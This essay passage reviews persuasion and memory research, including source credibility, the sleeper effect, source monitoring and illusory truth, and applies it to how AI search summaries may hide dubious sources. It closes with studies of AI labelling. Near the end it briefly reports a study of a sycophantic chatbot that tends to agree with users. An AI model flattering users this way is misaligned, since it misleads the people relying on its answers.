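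That is a moderate effect, but it compares a good source with a bad one. To measure how much protection a bad source's name gives, we need to know how persuasive the message is without it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), an analysis of 72 sets of results, found that people who read a message with no source information agreed with it more than people who received no message, by 0.56. When the message came with a discounting cue, such as an untrustworthy source or a note calling it false, the difference was 0.19. Studies that tested the two versions against each other found a gap of 0.31. The cue therefore cancelled between half and two-thirds of the message's effect, but the message still persuaded readers a little.

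Both analyses left out experiments in which readers didn't see the dubious source as dubious. This makes sense for studying the effects of distrust, but it means the figures describe people who noticed the cue. A reader who never looks at the name above a forum post won't discount the post because of who wrote it.

Among people with no existing opinion on a subject, the credible source's advantage was 0.75 for those who knew little or only a moderate amount about it, and 0.78 for those who saw the message only once. Among people who probably had an opinion already, it was around 0.3, and how well they knew the subject made little difference. Kumkale and colleagues argue that people who have an opinion, or enough knowledge to assess the argument, rely on that, while people with neither fall back on a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right.

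The woman looking up vinegar is close to this last case. She has no view on the remedy, can't judge the physiology, and will read one answer once. Many searches are like this, since people tend to look up things they don't know. If the old experiments are a guide, source names influence readers most on the kind of question for which people now read a summary. This evidence is imperfect, because researchers had to estimate from the published descriptions what participants already knew, and they compared separate studies that also varied in other ways.

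The largest initial advantage also faded fastest, falling from 0.78 to 0.27 among people with no prior opinion who saw a message once. Messages with no source information lost only about 0.07 over a similar period, so people weren't simply forgetting everything they had read.

### Short claims with and without a name

Most of these experiments used arguments of a page or two. A search summary is closer to a series of short claims, and Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues tested claims of that length in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020). In their first experiment, 87 students in Oslo rated 60 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). A third of the statements came with an expert source, a third with a layperson and a third with no source. A statement about the size of the University of Oslo might come from the university or from "Restorer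 Ingvild Fosse", whose job was unrelated to the topic.

A second experiment repeated this with 91 students. A third, with 64 students in Mannheim, made the statements look like Facebook news posts. It replaced the experts with real news outlets and the laypeople with invented ones, such as "KKN" in place of CNN.

| Experiment | Good source | No source | Weak source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts and laypeople | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.73 |
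| 2. Experts and laypeople | 4.55 | 4.17 | 3.88 |
| 3. Real and invented news outlets | 3.90 | 3.49 | 3.43 |

In the first two experiments, hiding a layperson's name raised belief in the statement by about 0.3 points. This is a small example of laundering, with no AI or rewriting involved. In the third, hiding the name of an invented outlet, such as "KKN", made no significant difference, perhaps because the students already treated a post without a source as suspect. They did distrust the invented outlets when asked about them, rating them 3.5 out of 9 for trustworthiness on average, compared with 7.0 for the real ones.

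Even with an irrelevant layperson's name attached, the average rating in the first two experiments stayed above 3.5, the middle of the scale. The students may have discounted too little. Their ratings may also have been reasonable, because Nadarevic and colleagues took the statements from news and political sources and did not check which were true. None of these scales converts into probabilities, so the experiments can't show whether people discount as much as Bayes' rule would require.

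The second and third experiments also tested repetition. The students first saw half of the statements without any source and rated how interesting they were. When they later judged whether the statements were true, they rated the familiar ones higher, by 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.25 in the third. The increase was about the same whatever the source. In the second experiment, one earlier reading therefore offset more than half of the drop in ratings caused by a layperson's name. In a fourth experiment, having seen a contradictory version of a headline made people believe it less.

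If a reader sees the vinegar claim in a summary and then opens the forum to check it, the claim is already familiar when she sees where it came from. The effect of a single earlier reading is small, but it works against the discount that the forum's name should produce.

### Settings in which the source made no difference

Outside the laboratory, people may pay less attention to labels. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* describes a field study in university residences, where signs encouraged students to take the stairs. The signs attributed the message either to a doctor and the *New England Journal of Medicine* or to a student and Facebook, and the difference did not seem to matter. The researchers suggest that residents may not have noticed the source, or may have trusted every sign equally because the residence office had approved them all.

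If the second explanation is right, people trusted the Facebook message more because of the building where it appeared, even though its real source was printed on it. According to the laundering view, a search engine has the same effect on a forum post. But the study did not test this explanation, and several others are possible.

In *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags*, people browsed blog posts about a medical treatment and then rated how well it worked. The credibility of the sources had no effect on those ratings. Browsing several posts may give people enough information that they rely less on who the source is, which would fit the pattern Kumkale and colleagues found.

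*Source memory for advertisements* reports that people found product claims less credible when a label said they came from advertising rather than independent testing, and that the label had a stronger effect on claims that already sounded plausible. Readers therefore probably need to see the source more for something like the vinegar tip than for the glue on the pizza.

### The sleeper effect

The source effect could fade simply because people who read the credible version gradually return to their old opinions. But some researchers have reported a "sleeper effect", in which people who distrusted a message at first come to agree with it *more* as time passes.

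Researchers first noticed it while studying American soldiers who watched army propaganda films during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen a film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. There are three main accounts of why this might happen:

- **Forgetting.** People forget the source sooner than they forget the message. Once the source has gone, nothing holds the message back.
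- **Dissociation.** People still remember the source, but the link between source and message weakens. In a phrase quoted by Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, someone may "remember what was said without thinking about who said it".
- **Differential decay.** The message and the cue act like two messages pushing in opposite directions, and the push from the cue wears off sooner.

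The third account, proposed by Pratkanis and colleagues, is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose an article raises agreement by 8 points and a warning about its author lowers it by 8, so agreement doesn't change at first. The article's effect halves every eight weeks and the warning's effect halves every two. After four weeks, the article still adds 5.7 points and the warning subtracts only 2. Agreement has risen by 3.7 points, although the reader has learned nothing new. Later it falls again, because the article's effect is wearing off too.

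Hovland and Weiss began with the forgetting account, but most of their readers could still name the source after four weeks, so they proposed dissociation instead, meaning that readers stop connecting the source with the message. Kumkale and Albarracín object that this evidence was weak because the recall figures combined articles that showed a sleeper effect with articles that did not. In the 11 sets of results that allowed a better test, the effect was larger where fewer people remembered the cue to discount the message. They also point out that the two accounts are hard to tell apart, since nobody can prove that a memory has vanished rather than become hard to retrieve.

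### The dispute over whether it is real

In Hovland and Weiss's study, agreement rose among readers of the untrustworthy versions of all four articles, by between 0.13 and 0.32, but none of these rises was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results are less dramatic than the last sentence of an abstract of the paper: "Lies, in fact, seemed to be remembered better than truths."

Much of the argument since then has been about what counts as a sleeper effect. In a *relative* sleeper effect, the gap between a credible and a dubious source closes only because agreement with the credible source's message falls. In an *absolute* one, agreement with the dubious source's message rises, and by more than it does among people who never saw the message. Researchers easily found relative effects but hardly ever found absolute ones. A 1973 review advised psychologists to assume that there was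 no effect. The following year, Gillig and Greenwald reported seven tests on 656 people, none of which showed an absolute effect.

Gruder and colleagues replied in 1978 that most of these tests could not have worked. The message has to be persuasive, the cue has to suppress its influence completely at first, and readers have to stop connecting the cue with the message before the message itself wears off. When Gruder and colleagues met these conditions, they found the effect.

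Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 17 experiments, changing the procedure as they went. In the first 16, people at computers read a series of short messages about consumer products or policies and gave their opinion after a delay of at most 20 further screens. Agreement rose significantly in only five of the experiments' 29 separate tests. Three times, the team found an effect but failed to repeat it in a later experiment. Four of the five significant increases came when the discounting cue appeared after the message. In the last experiment, which reused Gruder's materials and waited six weeks, agreement rose by 0.30 when the cue came after the full message and fell by 0.08 when it came first.

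The order of source and message may matter because a warning changes how people read. *The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests that a low-credibility source can act as a forewarning, putting people on guard before they read the message. If the warning comes afterwards, they have already taken in the argument.

Kumkale and Albarracín's combined figures show a clear relative effect. Between the two tests, agreement rose by 0.08 among people given a discounting cue and fell by 0.21 among those given a credible source. But agreement also rose by 0.08 among people who had read nothing, so on average there was no absolute effect. An absolute effect appeared only when the cue came after the message and people had the ability or motivation to think about what they read. In those conditions, agreement rose by about 0.25.

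That last figure comes from few studies. Kumkale and Albarracín list ten sets of results in which the cue came last and the subject mattered to the readers. Seven are from Gruder's 1978 report, and two are from the replication by Pratkanis and colleagues. The rise was 0.22 when the cue was a note that the message was wrong, but only 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. Even when the source was named after the message, the rise was only about 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero.

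A summarizer mostly removes names and signs of who is speaking, and these cues produced almost no later rise in persuasion. The sleeper effect in its strict sense is therefore a poor reason to expect forum readers to end up believing the forum's tips. There is better evidence that the persuasive advantage of a good source over a bad one shrinks by about 40% in a couple of weeks.

### Reminding people of the source

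A reader who stops discounting a message might have decided that the source was not so bad, or might no longer think of the source. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by waiting three weeks and then reminding some people of the source just before asking for their opinion again.

Kumkale and colleagues put the credible source's initial advantage in this experiment at 0.35. After three weeks, it had fallen to 0.02 among the 96 people who got no reminder, but was 0.75 among the 90 who got one. The groups were small, so the reminder may not have doubled the original effect, but it clearly brought the effect back.

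This shows that people were still willing to discount the message, but they needed to have its source in mind when they gave their opinion. That is an argument for displaying the source when someone is deciding what to do. The result doesn't show whether people had forgotten the source or only stopped connecting it with the message, because a reminder would help in either case.

### A cue that has faded and a cue that never appeared

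In a sleeper effect, a person sees a warning and discounts the message, but the warning's effect later fades. An AI summary can also leave her believing something without its source in mind, but she may never have seen the warning. Without that early protection, she can believe the claim too strongly from the start.

Kumkale and Albarracín's data include both situations. The table gives agreement compared with people who read no message:

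| What came with the message | Right after reading | At the later test |
|---|---|---|
| A discounting cue | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| No information about the source | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| A credible source | 0.63 | 0.30 |

People given no source were at first almost as persuaded as people given a credible one. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that these readers assumed the source was credible because nothing suggested otherwise. By the later test, an average of about two and a half weeks after reading, the three groups look much alike. The rows draw on different sets of studies, so small differences between them mean little. Studies that directly compared credible with dubious sources still found a gap of 0.24 at that point, but in studies that compared a discounting cue with no source information, the gap shrank from 0.31 to 0.02.

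If summaries work the same way, hiding the source does most of its damage early. The woman who reads the summary and buys vinegar that evening does so at a time when seeing the forum's name would still have deterred her. If she instead remembers the tip a month later, when she next gets cramps, it may make little difference whether she read it in the summary or on the forum. People most need to know the source for decisions they make straight after searching, such as whether to cancel an appointment or send money.

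The table may understate the effect of a visible source, for two reasons. First, everyone in these experiments had to read the message. On a page of links, a reader can skip a forum she doesn't trust, and a tip she never reads can't persuade her later. Second, a summary carries the name of the search engine or chatbot, which readers might trust more or less than a message with no named source.

Putting a link beside a summary also changes the order in which people learn things. A results page usually shows the site's name first, whereas people reading a summary take in the claim before they find out, if they do at all, that it rests on a forum post. Pratkanis and colleagues got most of their sleeper effects this way, by presenting the message before the cue to discount it. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers also put its caveat after the claims, in the sixth paragraph. Nobody appears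 to have tested whether discounting fades sooner when it happens after clicking a link than when it happens before reading, and the weak results for source names suggest that any difference would be small.

### Good sources lose their names too

Hiding names also hurts good sources. In the three experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues, removing the name of an expert or a real news outlet lowered belief in a statement by 0.30, 0.38 and 0.41 points. This drop was about the same size as the change from hiding a layperson's name in the first experiment, larger in the second, and the only significant change in the third. Messages that make an argument seem to depend less on a good name than one-sentence claims, which give the reader nothing else to judge by. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, a credible source added only 0.09 to a message with no source, which was not significant.

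Most claims in search summaries are short, and most don't come from forums. Social media and similar platforms made up only about 14% of the citations in the crawl of Google's overviews described earlier. Hiding sources would therefore lower belief in a sound claim, such as a hospital's advice to see a doctor about leg cramps, more often than it would raise belief in a weak one, unless the search engine's own name gave readers enough reason to trust the claim.

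## What readers remember about where a claim came from

In Kelman and Hovland's experiment, people began to discount a dubious source again once the researchers reminded them of it. A reader at home gets no such reminder, so if the woman with leg cramps thinks of vinegar a month after her search, she has to work out for herself where the idea came from.

### How people work out where a memory came from

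*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out what is now the main account of how people identify the source of a memory. On this account, memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from whatever else they remember, such as sights, sounds, the place, or their feelings or thoughts at the time. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so concludes that she heard it on the radio.

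People also use what they know about the world. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, describe a person who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. Most judgements about sources are quicker than this, and people tend to make the slower check when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Errors are more common when two sources look alike or say similar things, when people paid little attention at first, and when they have to judge in a hurry. Children and older adults make more errors than young adults, especially when the sources are similar.

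People can also mistake their own conclusions for something they were told. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, they often remember hearing that he broke it. A reader might do the same with a careful summary, and remember reading that vinegar helps after reading only that it may help.

### Two predictions about summaries

On the forum, the woman would have seen the username, the sloppy typing and the reply about a sore stomach, all of which she could remember later. A hospital's page would have looked quite different. In a summary, the vinegar tip and the hospital's advice might appear one sentence apart, in the same typeface and tone. If she later remembers both, she has few details to help her work out which one came from the forum. A link with the forum's name would add one detail, but a small one compared with a whole page.

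She would then have to guess the source from what seems plausible. A tidy sentence about a tablespoon of vinegar in warm water sounds like medical advice, so she might decide she read it on a health website.

AI summaries resemble one another and don't look much like forums, so she might easily remember that she read about vinegar in an AI summary, even if she had no idea where the claim originally came from. That would be useful to someone who distrusts AI. The framework therefore predicts worse memory for the original source, but not necessarily for the fact that an AI wrote the text.

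### A memory test with AI and human websites

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people remember if a claim came from an AI. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz by looking things up online. The participants read short descriptions of six websites. Three of the sites, like ChatGPT, had content written by AI, and the other three, like Wikipedia, had content written by people, but the researchers did not point this out.

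The participants then read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the six sites. The researchers had chosen statements that most people would be unsure about and assigned them to the sites at random. After an unrelated task, the participants took a surprise memory test. It mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones, and participants had to say whether each statement was new and, if not, which site it came from.

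Counting correct answers would not be enough to show what people remember, because they can guess. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT's site that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts, and later says she read it on Gemini's. She named the wrong site but the right kind of site. She might have remembered that an AI wrote the statement, or just guessed.

To separate memory from luck, Metzger and colleagues used a *multinomial processing tree*, a model that treats each answer as the end of a series of steps and estimates the probability of each step:

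1. The person either recognizes the statement or doesn't.
2. If she recognizes it, she may remember the exact site.
3. If she has forgotten the site, she may still remember whether AI or people wrote it. She then picks one of the three sites of that kind.
4. If she remembers neither, she guesses the kind and then the site.

Someone who doesn't recognize a statement may call it new, or may guess that it is old and then guess a site.

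The estimates come from the pattern of mistakes. Suppose people recognize 100 statements from AI sites but don't remember the exact site for any of them. If they only guess, and guess each kind of site equally often, they will name an AI site for about 50 statements. If they remember the kind of site for 40 statements, they will name an AI site for those 40 and for half of the other 60, which makes 70. The model does this calculation in reverse, using a figure like 70 to estimate one like 40. It also uses the answers to new statements, which have no source to remember.

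| What the model estimates | AI sites | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the statement | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Remembering the exact site | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Remembering the kind of site, if the exact one is forgotten | 0.00 | 0.12 |

People recognized most of the statements but remembered almost nothing about where they had read them. The estimate of 0.12 for human sites is small but distinguishable from zero. The estimate of 0.00 for AI sites has a margin of error, so the true figure could be about 0.1. In the model, these estimates imply that when people said they had seen a statement before, they named the right site about 18% of the time if it came from an AI site and about 22% if it came from a human site, compared with 17% for picking one of the six sites at random.

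This result seems to count against the idea that readers will at least remember that an AI told them something, but it can't show that AI sources are harder to remember than other sources people have noticed. Memory for the specific sites was also close to zero, and Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have paid attention to sources at all. The participants had little reason to, since nothing depended on whether the trivia was true. The researchers plan a follow-up that makes the sources more prominent.

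If the result holds for sources that people notice, it matters for readers wary of AI. Metzger and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted a text less when they believed that an AI had written or helped to write it. A wary reader may discount an AI summary while reading it, but a week later she can't discount its claims for that reason if she has forgotten that they came from an AI.

### Mixing up one's own ideas with a chatbot's

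People forget an AI's part even in their own work. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people in Britain and the United States to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each person came up with 40 short ideas, half with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later, they saw their sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the sentence had been their own work or done with AI.

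| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |

Memory was worst when people had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. When they had taken an idea from the chatbot and explained it themselves, they did worse than chance at identifying the idea's source. The test showed them only the finished sentence, so they probably recognized their own wording and concluded that the idea was theirs too.

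The source-monitoring framework predicts this behavior. About 58% of participants said they used the writing style, such as tone, grammar or length, to help them decide. Style is a good guide to an idea's source only when the words and the idea come from the same place. Participants also had little sense of when style was misleading them. In the two mixed conditions, their confidence about the idea's source averaged about 80 out of 100 and was not reliably higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

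The study concerns people's own writing, which they generally remember better than what they have only read, so its percentages don't apply to someone reading a search result. But a search summary also takes its wording from one source and its claim from another. A reader who went by the style would credit the claim to the product, or to the sort of expert who writes that way, rather than to the forum, though Zindulka and colleagues did not test this.

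### When people keep track of untrustworthy sources

Experiments on advertising give a better idea of how well people remember a source they have reason to distrust. In the first of two experiments in *Source memory for advertisements*, 122 students read 80 claims about invented brands. Each claim had a coloured label above it, either "Advertisement" or the name of an independent product-testing foundation. The students rated how credible each claim was, spent about ten minutes on a different task and then took a surprise memory test.

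At first, they rated plausible claims from the foundation 1.37 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, and plausible advertisements 0.66. By the test, the gap had fallen from 0.71 points to 0.27. Almost all of the change came from the foundation's claims losing credibility, and the advertisements gained none.

By then, the students had forgotten most of the labels. According to a multinomial model like the one Metzger and colleagues used, they remembered the source of at most 37% of the claims they recognized. In the second experiment, with 111 students, the highest figure was 24%.

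When readers had forgotten a claim's label, they guessed its source by how plausible the claim seemed. They were more likely to attribute an unconvincing claim to advertising and a sensible one to the foundation, although the researchers had assigned the labels at random. An advertiser therefore benefits from making a modest claim, because people find it more believable when they read it and are less likely to think of it later as an advertisement.

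The paper also describes a study by Fragale and Heath in which people read urban myths about contaminated food. The more often they had read a myth, the more likely they were to attribute it to *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine, instead of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. Repetition had presumably made the myths more believable, and people attributed the more believable myths to a better source. If the woman believes the vinegar tip because a summary stated it confidently, she may later misremember reading it in a respectable source.

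The same research team then studied what makes people pay more attention to sources. In the most useful of the four experiments in *Coping with high advertising exposure* (Bell, Mieth and Buchner, 2022), the researchers presented claims from two research institutes with equally neutral names. They told 90 students that both institutes were respectable. They told another 89 that one was respectable and that the other belonged to a fraudulent advertising agency and had misled customers.

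Students who thought both institutes were respectable remembered the source of only 5% of the claims they recognized, compared with 33% for students who knew one was dishonest. These students remembered the honest institute about as well as the dishonest one, so the warning seems to have made them pay attention to sources in general.

Source memory was also higher when more of the labelled claims were advertisements. In another of the experiments, it was 0.36 when three-quarters of the claims were advertisements and 0.23 when a quarter were. These students had rated every claim for credibility, which could have made them unusually alert. But in an online version where people only read the claims, the figures were 0.41 and 0.31.

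People who had forgotten where a claim came from also tended to suspect it was an advertisement. Even when only a quarter of the claims were advertisements, they guessed "advertising" for about half of the claims they recognized but whose source they could not remember. This protects them from some bad claims, but it also leads them to treat many good ones as advertisements.

These results suggest another explanation for the near-zero figures in the study by Metzger and colleagues. Their participants may have seen no important difference between the six websites, like the students who thought both institutes were respectable. A person reading an AI summary could be in the same position, because one product presents all the claims without any sign that some deserve less trust.

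### Whether forgetting the source makes a claim seem truer

The boost from repetition that Nadarevic and colleagues found is called the *illusory truth effect*. One explanation is that people forget where they first read a statement, find it familiar, and assume they learned it somewhere reliable. If this were the main cause, the effect should grow over time as people forget more, much as the forgetting account of the sleeper effect predicts for persuasion.

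Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested this on 567 people in Britain. The participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, without judging whether they were true. They then rated some of those statements alongside new ones, from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). They did this immediately and again a day, a week and a month later, with different statements each time.

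| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect shrank, although the forgetting explanation predicts that it would grow. This fits better with the idea that people mistake familiarity for a sign of truth, since familiarity fades. Forgetting could still have played a part if fading familiarity reduced belief more than forgetting increased it.

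The statements in this study had no named source, so the participants had no reason to distrust them and no warning that they could later forget. Bell and colleagues cite earlier experiments that more closely resemble the forum case, in which people saw statements labelled as false and later believed some of them, apparently because the statements were still familiar and the labels were not. Forgetting a warning can therefore do harm, but forgetting doesn't seem to make an ordinary claim more believable with each passing week.

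For search engine users, repetition may be riskier in the first few minutes, when they go from the summary to the pages it links to.

### The reply that people have always forgotten sources

Someone who thinks that summaries do little harm could use most of this evidence to support that view. People forgot sources long before AI summaries existed. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* reports that people seem to acquire most of their beliefs without recording the source. In the advertising experiments, students forgot most of the labels in about ten minutes, even though the labels were large and coloured. If the woman would have forgotten the forum anyway, a summary that hides it doesn't change what she remembers.

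This is a strong reply for decisions made weeks later. It is consistent with the persuasion experiments, in which it made little difference after a couple of weeks whether a message had come with a discounting cue or with no source information.

It is weaker for readers who have a reason to be suspicious. The students who knew that one institute was dishonest could remember the source of about a third of the claims they recognized. A summary that didn't show its sources would reduce that to zero, because readers can't remember a source they never saw. They would have been guessing about the other two-thirds anyway, but hiding the source would still remove details that could have improved their guesses, such as a vague memory of messy typing or of people arguing.

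The one-third figure is probably close to the most that she could lose through a summary. It comes from students who received an explicit warning about one of only two institutes and took the test soon afterwards. People who skim a dozen websites and think back a month later would surely remember less.

### What a direct test would compare

None of these experiments compared memory for a claim read on its original page with memory for the same claim read in a summary. A researcher could make this comparison with unfamiliar health claims, assigning each at random to a forum or a health service so that readers couldn't guess the source from how plausible the claim was. One group would read the claims on realistic pages from those sources. A second group would read them in AI summaries with links, and a third in summaries that also named the source in the same sentence as the claim.

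The participants would need a reason to care about the answers, such as choosing a remedy for a relative, because people who see no reason to track sources barely track them. The researcher would test them immediately, a week later and a month later, using different claims each time, as Henderson and colleagues did. Participants should always say how strongly they believe a claim before being asked where it came from, because asking about the source first would act as a reminder, like the one in Kelman and Hovland's experiment.

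A multinomial model could then estimate how often each group remembered that a claim came from the forum. If people who read the original pages remembered this more often than people who read the summaries, and also believed the forum's claims less, that would be good evidence that summaries do harm by making readers less likely to remember the source. If both groups had forgotten nearly everything after a week and believed the claims equally, the loss of source cues would matter mainly while people were reading and deciding.

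## How far AI summaries change what readers believe

Laundering happens only if readers trust a summary more than the claim's source and the software's checking justify. In the vinegar example, the woman gave the summary a likelihood ratio of 9, but that figure was invented, and nobody appears to have measured the ratio in real readers. Several experiments have measured whether and how much a summary changes people's opinions.

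### One page of results with opposite summaries

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

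About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary, either above the results or in the middle of them. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the same headlines and snippets, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. One summary listed four supposed benefits of raw milk and no risks.

Participants then used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the product or practice, their intention to use it and their view of a related policy. The table shows how their ratings differed from those of people who saw no summary, with *d* in brackets.

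| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention | +0.15 (0.09) | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| Policy view | +0.06 (0.04) | −0.34 (−0.23) |

The paper says the policy questions were about restrictions, so the team presumably reversed those scores, with a negative figure meaning more support for restrictions. The benefit summaries' effects on intentions and policy views were not distinguishable from zero. However, the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in strength on any of the three outcomes, so the results don't show that warnings are more powerful than praise.

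These effects are small. If a reader of a benefit summary were paired at random with someone who saw no summary, the reader would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. The gap between readers of opposite summaries was larger, at 0.77 points, even though both groups were shown the same twelve results.

None of that gap was warranted. The summaries contained only information already on the page, and the researchers assigned each summary's slant at random, so it was not evidence about raw milk or fluoride. Readers may have assumed that the summary reflected the balance of the results below it.

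The experiment doesn't directly test whether AI summaries make untrusted content seem trustworthy. The team gave the results invented addresses, such as factcenter.com, so that the credibility of real sites would not affect the outcome. As a result, none of the summaries concealed a dubious source. Repetition may also explain part of the effect, because a summary repeats one side's claims and repetition alone can make a claim seem truer. No participants read the same summary attributed to a human author, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from trust in AI.

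Placement had a small effect on attitudes. Harm summaries lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference was 0.15 points and not significant. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic. This fits the older persuasion experiments, in which the source made the most difference to people with no opinion of their own. Benefit summaries reliably changed attitudes only among people who rated their general trust in AI above 3.43 out of 6, but the effect of harm summaries on attitudes did not vary significantly with trust. Participants answered the questions about familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary could have influenced their answers.

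### Summaries against the reviews they summarize

Participants in that study could not open any of the results. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people read both a summary and some of the text it is supposed to represent.

In one study, 278 people in the United States imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they first read the seller's description from Amazon. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each step, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

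The researchers edited Amazon's own summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, which covered the same features. The reviews were also either all positive or all negative, so sometimes they agreed with the summary and sometimes they contradicted it. The measure of influence was simple:

influence = (rating after reading − rating before reading) × direction

The direction is +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, so a positive result always means the reader moved towards the text's view.

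On average, a summary moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points. According to the study's statistical model, the shift was about 0.89 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after them. Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people moved 0.67 points further towards the reviews than they otherwise did, but only 0.08 points further towards the summary.

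Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first. By the same model, a negative summary shown first lowered feelings about the product by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. Some of this difference may come from the scale, since people who already like a product after reading the seller's description can't rate it much higher. But the difference suggests that a false accusation in a summary, like the one against the Munich publishers, could lower readers' opinions more than false praise would raise them.

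These results are encouraging for people who read the sources. Someone who found the forum reply about a sore stomach would probably revise her opinion of vinegar, even after reading a confident summary. But most people don't open the sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which is based on a month of browsing by 900 American adults, people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits.

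People may not always notice that a summary is distorted, even if they read the sources. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Govers and colleagues, in which AI summaries of social media threads led people to see polarized discussions as balanced.

### Influence that people did not report

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings further than the reviews in about 27% to 28%, or nearly twice as often. (The paper gives almost the same percentages for cases in which the summary had more influence *and* people ranked the reviews higher. Those cases are only part of the total, so the true total could be larger.)

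Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much summaries affect them. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI."

Part of the mismatch may come from the order in which people read the sources. If a negative summary comes first and lowers someone's rating by two points, reviews that agree with it may not move the rating any further, so all the measured influence is assigned to the summary. The participant could reasonably call the reviews more helpful because they confirmed the complaint with first-hand detail. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance. Still, participants had some sense of what had influenced them, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have moved them more.

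### What happens when people know that a text is by AI

A defender of AI summaries can point out that people often trust writing less when it is labelled as AI-generated. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI use in news writing, describes several experiments that found this. In one, an "AI-generated" label made people think headlines were less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. In another, readers trusted news articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, even though they judged the articles accurate and fair.

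*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated pattern with research summaries. In the study, 69 people with machine-learning expertise read abstracts of scientific papers. Some were the original human-written abstracts, some had been edited by a small language model, and some had been written by the model from the full paper. About half the participants knew which kind they were reading. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

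| Abstract | Authorship hidden | Authorship disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Disclosure raised trust in the abstracts that people had written or helped to write and left trust in the AI-written ones about the same. The AI-written abstracts therefore went from the most trusted to the least trusted, even though trust in them did not fall. The study had so few participants that these differences may be partly due to chance.

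Readers who were not told who had written an abstract did no better than guessing when asked to identify this, and their trust did not vary significantly with who they thought had written it. When participants compared three labeled versions of a paper's abstract, 55% preferred the AI-edited one. The participants were all experts who used language models, so other readers might react differently.

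Ratings of a text are only indirect evidence about belief. Experiments that measured persuasion have mostly found that labels make little difference:

- In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Some participants read that an AI or a person had written the message, and 94.6% of them believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion or on how accurate the messages seemed.
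- In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), talking to a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence.
- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that tends to agree with its users. Among 2,610 people, a plain AI label did not change opinions of the chatbot. More explicit warnings lowered trust in it slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but did not make it less influential.

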